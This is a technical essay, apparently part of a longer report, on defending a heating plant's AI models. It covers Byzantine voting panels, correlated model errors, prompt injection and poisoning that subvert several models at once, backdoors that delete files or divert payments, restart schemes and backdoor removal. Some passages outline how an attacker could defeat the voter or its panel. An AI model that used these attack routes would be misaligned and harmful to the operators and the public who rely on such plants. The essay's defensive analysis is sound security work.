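Running several models is a form of redundancy, which works well for machine parts that wear out because they rarely fail at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in NASA's archive, cautions that the same benefit does not follow directly for software, which fails because of mistakes in its design. Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, just as copies of a model contain any backdoor the original has. The models therefore also need to differ in design, training or supplier.

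### How many models does a vote need?

A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including going silent, giving a wrong answer, or sending different answers to different recipients. A subverted model fits this description because the attacker chooses what it does.

If a trusted voter collects the answers, 2f + 1 replicas (parallel components) are enough to tolerate f bad ones, because the remaining f + 1 good replicas outnumber them.

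Without a trusted voter, the replicas have to exchange messages and agree among themselves. In the standard setting, tolerating f bad replicas this way takes 3f + 1 replicas in total, because messages can be late. The f bad replicas may never reply, so each replica can wait for only n − f answers, where n is the total number of replicas. The missing answers may come from good replicas that are merely slow, so as many as f of the answers received may still be bad. The good answers, at least n − 2f of them, must outnumber the f bad ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes a protocol that needs only 3f + 1 replicas and prevents the good ones from settling on different results, even if an attacker delays the messages.

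| Arrangement | To tolerate one bad replica | To tolerate two | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted voter (2f + 1) | 3 | 5 | The attacker cannot alter the voter or forge another replica's answer, and the good replicas give the same correct answer |
| Agreement among replicas (3f + 1) | 4 | 7 | Good replicas follow the protocol and produce the same result from the same input, and messages eventually arrive |

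Both arrangements fail if more than f replicas are bad. Some designs for AI also assume that nobody is attacking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, uses majority voting with 2f + 1 agents and treats model errors as "incorrect but not adversarial", which may be reasonable for ordinary mistakes but does not cover subversion.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three models each judge whether a boiler is safe, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are:

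3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073

The vote is therefore wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases. This assumes that models that are wrong all give the same answer, as they must when the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe". If the models could be wrong in many different ways, there would sometimes be no majority.

When one cause defeats several supposedly independent components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose that 30 percent of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading passage in a textbook they all learned from. This cause makes all three wrong in 1.5 percent of cases (30 percent of 5 percent). In the remaining 98.5 percent, each model errs about 3.6 percent of the time, and the majority is wrong about 0.37 percent of the time:

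0.015 + 0.985 × 0.0037 ≈ 0.019

The vote is now wrong in about 1.9 percent of cases. That is still better than a single model, but adding more models with the same weakness could not bring the error rate below 1.5 percent.

If an attacker controls one of the three models and the other two err independently, the attacker wins whenever either of those two is wrong, which happens in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of cases. The subverted model can't outvote the other two when both are right, but the panel still errs about twice as often as one sound model would. With five models, one of them subverted, the panel would be wrong in about 1.4 percent of cases. The 2f + 1 rule leaves out these errors because it assumes that good replicas are always right.

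All of these figures also assume that cases arrive at random, but an attacker who writes one of the maintenance reports can choose the case. About one ordinary report in 138 fools the majority if the models' errors are independent, and the shared cause raises that to one in 54. An attacker who can test reports on copies of the models can find one that works in an afternoon and then use it every time. Protection against this attacker depends on whether any input fools two of the three models, which an average error rate doesn't measure.

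### Programs that failed together

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, written by students at two American universities. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

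Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the rates observed, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmers were students who had worked separately at two universities, and all the common faults found in the preliminary analysis occurred at both. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Some parts of the problem were harder than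 the rest, and the programmers made similar mistakes on them.

Knight and Leveson counted a test as failed if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two versions could fail the same test with different errors, which a voter might have detected. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

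Writing every program several times is expensive, so the method stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the method again. If one model writes all the versions, though, they are less diverse than versions written by 27 students.

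### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

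Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes it harder for an operator to get both quality and diversity, because the three best models on the market will tend to make similar mistakes.

More recent models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, so a vote among them could be right on at most 94.8 percent. Chen also used the correlations between each pair of models' errors to predict how often all the models would fail together. The result was 2.3 percent, less than half the actual figure. Measuring models two at a time therefore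 underestimates the risk that they all fail together. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar gap on programming tasks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was 72 percent accurate, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all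 nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

Majority votes also did poorly compared with the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

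| Test | Models on the panel | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These comparisons slightly understate the value of voting, because an operator can't know which model is best before marking the answers. They also leave out the reason for having a panel here, which is that the best model might be the subverted one.

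Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of this false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The experiment covered 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. For two models that each err 5 percent of the time, the formula gives false agreement of about 2.0 percent at the higher correlation and 1.5 percent at the lower one. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.25 percent. Error rates in the experiment were much higher,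 and false agreement fell only from 9.8 percent for same-family pairs to 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The shared cause in the boiler example is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29, so 1.9 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often a vote among three such models would be wrong through ordinary mistakes. The real rate may be higher, because Kohli's judges were more strongly correlated.

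### One attack that reaches every model

The models on a panel may share training data, a base model, a supplier's systems or an input. An attacker can use any of these to cause errors in several models at once, rather than waiting for accidental errors to coincide.

Developers take much of their training text from the same public web, so poisoned documents placed on popular websites could end up in the training data of competing companies. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to compromise models of every size they tested. Nobody has documented such an attack across companies, but buying a model from a second company would not rule one out.

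Many products are also adaptations of the same open base model, and some backdoors survive further training. Brand names don't reliably show which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Even unrelated models may run on the same cloud service, use the same software library or come from the same download site. An intruder who compromises what they share can alter all the models.

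Prompt injection is the easiest way to subvert several models at once. Replicas can agree only if they work from the same input, so an instruction hidden in a maintenance report reaches all of them. An attack written for one model often works on others, because they all receive instructions and material as one run of text. The test of agents based on DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Claude showed that resistance varies between models, which gives a mixed panel some protection. But an attacker can put several injections in the same report, each adapted to a different model, and needs to hijack only two models out of three.

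*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a related objection to Byzantine fault tolerance. The standard theory assumes a fixed, known limit on the number of bad replicas, but a poisoned update or an injection that spreads between agents can push the number past that limit while the system is running, and the voter will not detect this.

### Byzantine voting for AI

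Several researchers have nevertheless proposed running multiple models for protection. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) recommend making each critical decision with 3f + 1 AI modules, so that the system can tolerate up to f faulty ones. Ideally, the modules would come from different vendors and have different designs and training data. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if one flaw affects more than f modules, and that tolerating a single faulty module can take four times the computing power.

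An example from deVadoss and Artzt shows a danger in majority rule. Four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. They present this as the system correctly overruling a faulty module. But if the four share a blind spot, or an attacker has fooled them all with the same image, the vote has overruled the only module that was right.

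*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, the scheme for approving changes to cloud systems, reports the most detailed figures. Its validators are language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and riskier changes need more of them. In tests on synthetic scenarios, a single model approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe changes. A panel built from one model approved 21.0 percent, so extra copies did not help. A diverse panel approved 0.3 percent, and the figure rose to 8.4 percent when the researchers simulated validators whose failures were fully correlated.

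This is the best evidence for diverse panels, and the benefit is much larger than the studies of shared errors would suggest. The different roles probably account for part of it, because unsafe approvals rose to 14.8 percent when all the validators had the same generic role. But the unsafe changes in the test were blunders, such as deleting the only usable backup. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* also lists injections that reach the validators as a threat, and the 0.3 percent figure for blunders is weak evidence of how a panel would handle an injection.

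Another approach gives more weight to confident answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports good results with 85.7 percent of the agents faulty, far beyond the classical limit of one third. No voting rule can do this without some additional source of trust. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) identifies that source as the agents' own confidence ratings, which the scheme implicitly assumes are honest even when the agents are malicious. A subverted model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Sound models can also share confident errors, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found with GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though in a small sample.

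Letting the models negotiate an agreement themselves is less promising still. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4 to 16 agents could settle on one number, with nothing at stake. Without any attacker, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. With malicious agents added, the groups rarely settled on a bad number, but they often failed to agree at all. The models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger one did much better, so stronger models might be able to agree reliably. For a critical function, though, a stalled negotiation is also a failure, and conventional software can count the models' votes without any negotiation.

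### Answers that never match word for word

Classical protocols compare answers byte by byte. Three sound models asked to write a work order will produce three different texts, so a strict voter would find no majority. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a common set of choices. That works for "raise, hold or lower the boiler temperature", but the vote doesn't check the rest of the work order, which could include a step that tells the crew to close the wrong valve.

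*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tried to certify that agents' answers agree in meaning. The software turned each answer into a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, and accepted a group of answers only if their points were close enough. The attackers in the test gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. The method hardly worked, because honest explanations differed more from one another than from the attacks. With the threshold set to reject 5 percent of honest answers, a trained model for comparing texts caught between 0 and 8 percent of the attacks. A simple fixed check of the wording caught 38 to 80 percent.

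Requiring a tighter output format helped more than improving how the outputs were compared. It reduced the variation among honest answers twentyfold, which made the attacks stand out. A plant that wants its models to vote on work orders should therefore have them fill in a form with a boiler number, a fault code and a deadline, and avoid free text for anything important.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has evaluator agents choose among the workers' answers, so the answers don't have to match. This method reached an accuracy of 71, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a simple majority. But it took about 221 seconds per request, and an injection passed along in a worker's answer can compromise the evaluators that read it.

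### Who guards the voter?

The voter picks the final answer, so an attacker who controls it can change that answer without subverting any of the models. The voter therefore has to meet the requirements for a reference monitor. A language model that reads the answers and chooses the best one cannot meet them. The voter should also run on separate hardware, like the decision module in later Simplex designs.

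Even a simple voter can have an exploitable rule. Xu and colleagues found one in their own protocol. Eight honest agents had voted 5 to 3 that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two malicious agents then joined the minority, and the published tie-breaking rule decided the 5 to 5 vote in the minority's favour, so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the minority's answer. Four lines of code fixed the problem, but the protocol's mathematical proofs, though all correct, had not revealed it.

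Having the replicas agree among themselves removes the central voter, but something still has to act on the result. If at most f replicas are faulty, a boiler controller could wait for f + 1 matching commands, since at least one must come from a good replica. The controller would have to count the commands and check who sent them, so it would become the trusted component.

### Where diversity helps

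Diversity is most useful when the attacker's method works on only one model. If one supplier's model out of three has a backdoor, and the other two really have a different origin, the trigger will change only one answer. The other two models will outvote it, and the disagreement may be the first sign of a compromise that no scanner would find. To detect the compromise this way, the operator has to record disagreements rather than let the voting system silently discard the minority answer.

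Numbers are easier to protect than text. If three sources report a boiler's temperature and one is false, the middle value always falls within the range of the two correct readings. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in physical systems, notes that estimation methods of this kind deal with corrupted sensor values. They do not help against delayed commands or tampered firmware.

A language model is best paired with a system that is not a language model. The Space Shuttle ran four computers with identical software and a fifth with independently written software, in case a design error disabled the other four. deVadoss and Artzt suggest using a simple rule-based system in the same role beside neural networks, and Simplex pairs its two controllers on the same principle. At the heating plant, a formula could calculate the required water temperature from the weather, unaffected by any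 text in a maintenance report, and flag any setting from the model that was several degrees off.

Fixed rules provide only a narrow check. On their own, they approved 34.7 percent of the unsafe changes in the cloud tests, more than a single language model did, because they could not take the circumstances into account. But their mistakes have different causes from the model's, and a sensor that the attacker cannot reach also gives them different input. Chen similarly concludes that the gains from using several language models come from models that fail on different questions, and that merely adding more models contributes little.

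The plant can also block an action when the models disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. If any one of three models can block a dangerous work order, and each independently misses 5 percent of such orders, all three miss about one in 8,000. With one model subverted, the other two both miss one in 400. The 30 percent of misses with a shared cause would raise both rates to at least 1.5 percent, and an injection that hijacks all three models would still get a dangerous order through.

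Giving every model a veto means that some good work orders will be blocked. If each of the three models independently objects to 5 percent of the good orders, together they will block about 14 percent, and a subverted model can block them all. Trains can wait safely at a red light, but a heating plant in January needs something else to take over the work while the models disagree.

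## Can restarts and clean restores remove a compromise nobody has detected?

A vote among several models protects the heating plant only while most of them are sound, and an attacker given months can subvert them one by one. Restarting every model from a clean copy each night, a technique called non-persistence, would undo some of that progress. It requires a known-good state, a stored version of the software, weights or data that the operator believes predates the compromise or is free of it. Because the restarts happen on a schedule rather than when an attack is detected, they have to be frequent enough to interrupt an attack before it does serious harm.

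### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

For a physical machine, engineers can calculate how frequent the restarts must be. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, rely on inertia. Even an attacker with complete control of the computer needs time to push the machine from a safe state into a dangerous one. If the computer always restarts before that time is up, the attacker can't cause physical damage. Their design repeats four steps:

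1. A timer restarts the computer, which reloads its software from read-only storage.
2. For a short interval, the computer keeps its network and debugging connections switched off and communicates only with the sensors and motors. A safety controller, like the backup in a Simplex design, runs the machine.
3. During this isolated interval, the computer calculates how long it could safely leave an attacker in full control, and sets the timer for the next restart. If no safe time exists because the machine is too close to its limits, the interval continues while the safety controller moves the machine away from them.
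4. The computer switches its connections back on, and the main controller runs the machine until the timer expires.

The timer is a separate piece of hardware that accepts only one setting after each restart, so an attacker who takes over the computer in the fourth step can't postpone the next restart. The design assumes that this takeover happens as soon as the connections return, and includes no way to detect it.

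A restart time is safe if it meets three conditions:

- Whatever commands the attacker sends, the machine stays within its limits until the next restart is complete.
- From any state the machine could have reached by then, the safety controller can keep it within its limits for a set period.
- By the end of that period, the machine is in the recoverable set, where the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

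Suppose a hot-water tank at the heating plant is 20 °C below its upper limit. The heater can warm it by at most 0.5 °C a minute, and the computer takes two minutes to restart. An attacker would need at least 20 / 0.5 = 40 minutes to reach the limit. The heater follows its last command while the computer restarts, so the attacker effectively controls it for those two minutes as well. The next restart must therefore begin within 38 minutes, minus a safety margin.

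Part of the margin is needed because the safety controller can't cool the tank instantly. If the heating element warms the water by another 1 °C after the controller switches it off, the restart must begin two minutes earlier, within 36 minutes. If the tank is only 2 °C below its limit, no time is left for the attacker, so the computer stays isolated until the tank has cooled. As with the cart's acceleration, the 0.5 °C per minute has to be a physical limit of the heater, not a software setting.

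### A helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a two-motor laboratory helicopter, which must not hit the surface below it, and to a simulated warehouse that must stay between 20 and 30 °C.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Time the computer takes to restart | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Longest safe time until the next restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
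| Share of time the main controller is available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The last row is an average weighted toward the states in which each system usually operates. The main controller is unavailable during restarts and isolated intervals, so the helicopter loses more than a third of its useful time even without an attack.

The researchers then attacked the helicopter's controller in three ways. They stopped the main control program, replaced its sensor readings with false ones, and switched off the fans as soon as each isolated interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface, but when they switched off the fans, it spent most of its time restarting or recovering and made no progress along its path. In the warehouse test, the outside temperature was 45 °C and the attacker turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the room passed 30 °C, and the safety controller cooled the room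 back down.

A heating plant is more like the warehouse than the helicopter, so frequent restarts would cause little disruption. They would protect the pipes and boilers from damage, but an attacker who returned after every restart could still supply water that was slightly too cool.

Restarting doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in, so Abdi and colleagues changed the order in which the computer started and ran its tasks to make a successful attack harder to repeat. They assume that the physical sensors' readings are correct, and their guarantee does not hold if an attacker jams the sensors.

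### When restarts help less

If the safe restart times are too short to be practical, an operator can restart on a fixed schedule without the guarantee. Let p be the probability that an attacker causes damage within one period after a fresh start. If every restart puts the attacker back at the beginning, the probability of damage within k periods is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding between one daily restart and the next, the chance that it succeeds at least once in a year is about 31 percent. If the daily chance is 1 percent, the yearly chance is about 97 percent. Restarts therefore work best against slow attacks that rarely succeed within one period. A nightly restart does little against a prompt injection that succeeds within a minute.

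Restarts can increase the risk of damage. In one of Abdi and colleagues' examples, attacks tend to succeed either soon after the start or much later. Restarting every 20 time units gives the attacker repeated chances at an early success, so between 100 and 380 time units the probability of damage is higher than it is without restarts.

If a system restarts only when a symptom appears, a compromise without symptoms can stay in place. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018), an unverified controller, such as a neural network, shares one computer with a verified backup. A hardware timer restarts the computer if the backup or the decision module misses a deadline. This works for crashes, but a subverted model that leaves those programs running on time would not trigger a restart. The design also does not cover changes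 to the logic of the trusted programs, which an intruder on the same computer might make.

Jagtap and colleagues add that the longer a restart takes, the fewer states the backup can handle, and for some machines it may not be able to handle any. A large AI model takes longer to load than a small control program, so the plant should start the safety controller first and let it run the boilers while the model loads.

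### What a reset leaves behind

Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored software may contain bugs but nothing malicious. Whether this is true of an AI system depends on where the compromise is.

| Where the compromise is | What an ordinary reset does | What removes the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | A new session clears it, until the agent reads the same document again | Starting a new session and keeping the document away from the agent |
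| Stored memory | The new session reads the poisoned record again | Deleting the record, or restoring a copy of the memory from before the poisoning |
| Swapped weights file | A restart loads the swapped file again if it is still on the server | Reloading the approved file from protected storage |
| Backdoor in the approved weights | Reloading the weights restores the backdoor | Repairing or replacing the model |
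| Serving software and tools | A restart removes code that exists only in working memory | Rebuilding the software from a clean copy |

A new session can carry over data from the old one. To save time, the server that runs a language model keeps intermediate calculations, called the KV state, for text it has already processed. If the operator removes an injected instruction from the conversation but the server keeps the calculations based on it, the instruction can still influence the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which leftover KV state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. A complete rollback therefore has to clean the conversation history, the agent's memory and the server.

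A backdoor in the approved weights defeats non-persistence altogether, because every restart loads a perfect copy of it.

### Which copy is clean?

A digital signature shows only that the supplier approved a file, so the plant also needs the file's provenance, which is a record of the base model, the training data and every later change. Provenance doesn't reveal a backdoor, but if somebody later discovers that a data set was poisoned, the operator can work out which versions of the model were trained on it.

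Choosing which backup to restore is hardest when nobody knows when the compromise happened. At the large Polish heat-and-power plant, an intruder was inside the network in March, nine months before the wiper attack. A backup from any of those months might have contained the intruder's changes. An operator who kept only the last 30 daily backups would have had none from before the break-in. Older backups are more likely to be clean, but restoring one loses more work and may bring back flaws that the operator has since repaired.

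If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents, every copy the operator received may contain the backdoor. The developer might still have a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from before the model reached those documents, but would need to know which documents were poisoned to use it. Retraining from scratch has the same problem, because reusing the poisoned data may give the new model the same backdoor. Few operators could afford to retrain a large model anyway, so their realistic option is to switch to a model of different origin.

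Memory is easier to restore because the operator can delete individual records, provided the system has kept track of where they came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that this information can disappear when an agent consolidates its notes. If the agent has merged a supplier's poisoned e-mail into a general note about pumps, deleting the e-mail leaves the attacker's instruction in the note. The operator then has to find every note that drew on the e-mail or restore the whole memory from an earlier copy.

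*SafeHarness* (2026) saves the agent's memory and working environment in each checkpoint, so that a rollback removes recent corruption. The system rolls back only after it has confirmed an attack, and it returns to the most recent checkpoint, which would still contain an instruction that an attacker planted weeks earlier. After a rollback, the system also takes away some of the agent's tools and returns them step by step as the agent completes a run of safe actions, but an attacker could wait until the agent had them all back.

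*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It notes that the system has to record which decisions each memory influenced as the agent makes them, because nobody can trace them afterwards without that record.

The plant could avoid the question of dates by applying non-persistence to memory as well. The agent would start each day with an empty memory or a short list of facts that a person had approved. It would lose useful experience, but a poisoned record would last no longer than a day unless somebody approved it.

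### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator with no clean copy of the model can only try to repair the one it has. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this is sometimes possible even if the backdoor is undetectable in the sense of the 2022 theorem. They compare such a repair to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them and does no harm if there were none.

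Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, with results that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The program is wrong on a random 15 percent of its inputs, and the user wants to know x + y. The user chooses a random number u and asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two answers. The u cancels, leaving x + y. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats this with many values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

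A similar method works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the heating plant's water should be at 60 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and 1.5 °C warmer for every degree colder it is outside. An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model answer 55 °C when it is exactly −10 °C outside. To get the correct answer for −10 °C, the operator asks the model about two other temperatures, −2 °C and 6 °C, and gets 63 °C and 51 °C. The line through these two points gives 75 °C at −10 °C, which is correct. The operator repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter.

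When an input has several variables, such as wind and time of day, the method chooses two points on a line through the case in question. The points depend on each other because both must lie on that line, but each on its own has to look like a random ordinary input. An attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs will then rarely have corrupted either point. Goldwasser and colleagues had to derive a special way of drawing the points, because picking the second one evenly along the line would not make it look random.

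They call a repair secure if its output is essentially the same as that of a clean model the defender would have accepted, whatever the attacker did to the original. The guarantee needs three things:

- The suspect model must be accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs. The operator can check this cheaply with a random sample.
- The correct answers must follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear function, to a polynomial, or to a function dominated by a limited number of input combinations, such as a shallow decision tree.
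- Ordinary inputs must be spread evenly over their range.

For decision-tree functions, the researchers can produce an entire clean model. They query the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then use fresh data to measure how much each matters. The attacker's choices have almost no effect on the result.

The repair magnifies small errors because the two points are often far from the case in question. For a linear function with n inputs, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of the clean model's only if the suspect model is normally accurate to within δ/(20n). With ten inputs, guaranteeing an answer within 2 °C would require the suspect model to be accurate to within 0.01 °C on nearly all ordinary inputs. The repair magnifies errors much more for polynomials. A refined version for linear functions uses fresh data to reduce the magnification somewhat and prevents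 the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no repair of this kind can be efficient for every task. If the correct answers have no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting new data and retraining. They list finding patterns that are common in real data as future work, and they call their evidence preliminary. The patterns in their proofs are far from a language model's judgement of a maintenance report. The water temperature fits one of them well, but the plant could write its own formula for a relationship that simple and do without the model.

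### Tests of backdoor removal in language models

Researchers have tried to remove backdoors from language models using methods that have not been proven to work. The simplest is to train the model further on clean examples. This weakens many backdoors, but Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that one designed to survive such training remained more than 99 percent effective.

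A more promising method is for the defender to plant a second backdoor and then remove it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared how different triggers change a model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the changes are in exactly the same direction, backdoors of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and backdoors of different types scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Since backdoors seem to share internal mechanisms, training the model to ignore a known trigger might also disable an unknown one.

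In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the method substantially reduced the success of unknown backdoors and kept the models useful. But the defender had to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. In the main tests, the backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, so the dummy backdoor did the same. The heating plant would have to guess whether its attacker wanted the model to steal data, divert payments or misjudge boilers.

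Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* and tested agents that use tools. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the model delete files, transfer money or send data to outsiders, and their triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style. The defender, who knew neither the trigger nor the malicious action, planted an unrelated backdoor and then removed it.

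Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones. Some of the others still worked fully or partly, and in some cases the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Removing the second backdoor then disabled most of the original backdoors that remained. In 35 of 40 tests, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time afterwards. The best variant, which trained the model to carry on with the user's task, met that threshold in 21 of 22 tests and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

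Backdoors were harder to erase when one model had several. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36 percent of them, although then removing the new one cleared the original backdoor in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model that behaved normally. Later training might therefore revive a backdoor that seems to be gone.

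This is the closest practical equivalent of washing one's hands, because an operator can apply it to any model whose weights it can change, without first finding a backdoor. Its main weakness is that the operator can't tell whether it worked. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. The plant would see a model that behaved well before and after the treatment, whether or not a backdoor remained. The backdoors in these tests also came from fine-tuning, and the method may work less well on those that an attacker plants during pretraining.

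Other repair methods depend even more on the type of backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two of them on a backdoor hidden in the embedding layer, where a model turns words into numbers. Across nine combinations of model and task, one method greatly reduced the attack's success rate in only two, by 37 and 55 percentage points, both with the same model, and the other method produced no large reductions.

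Repair is easier once somebody has discovered the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights to remove a specific backdoor, but the defender has to identify the trigger first. If the backdoor responds to a style of writing, blocking one trigger is not enough, because the attacker can write another text in that style. The defender then has to reconstruct the general rule from examples, which Kaneko expects to come from deliberate attack tests or incident investigations.

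### Undoing what an agent has already done

Restoring a clean model doesn't undo the payments the subverted model made or the messages it sent, and it can cause new damage. Many agent tools can save a checkpoint during a task and return to it after an error. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated what happens if the agent has acted in the outside world since the checkpoint.

Suppose the heating plant's agent pays a supplier and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays again. Banks guard against this by refusing a second request with the same reference number. An ordinary program would repeat its request exactly, but a language model writes the request from scratch and may use a different number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate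 payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back used approvals. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, restoring a checkpoint from before the deletion gives the agent an unused copy of the approval. A simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, but a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

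Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none of the frameworks ensured that an action happened exactly once. An agent restored to the same half-finished task every night could therefore pay the same bill every morning. A scheduled reset should return the agent to a state with no unfinished tasks, and the record of completed actions should be stored where the reset can't erase it and the agent can't alter it.

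Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps such a record. After a restore, it compares each new request with the earlier ones. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier answer instead of repeating the action. If the purpose has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. They had not yet built ACRFence, and a language model would make the comparison, so an attacker might be able to mislead it.

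*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, but lets the agent keep information from earlier attempts, which helps it avoid repeating mistakes. After an attack, that information could carry the injected instruction into the restored session.

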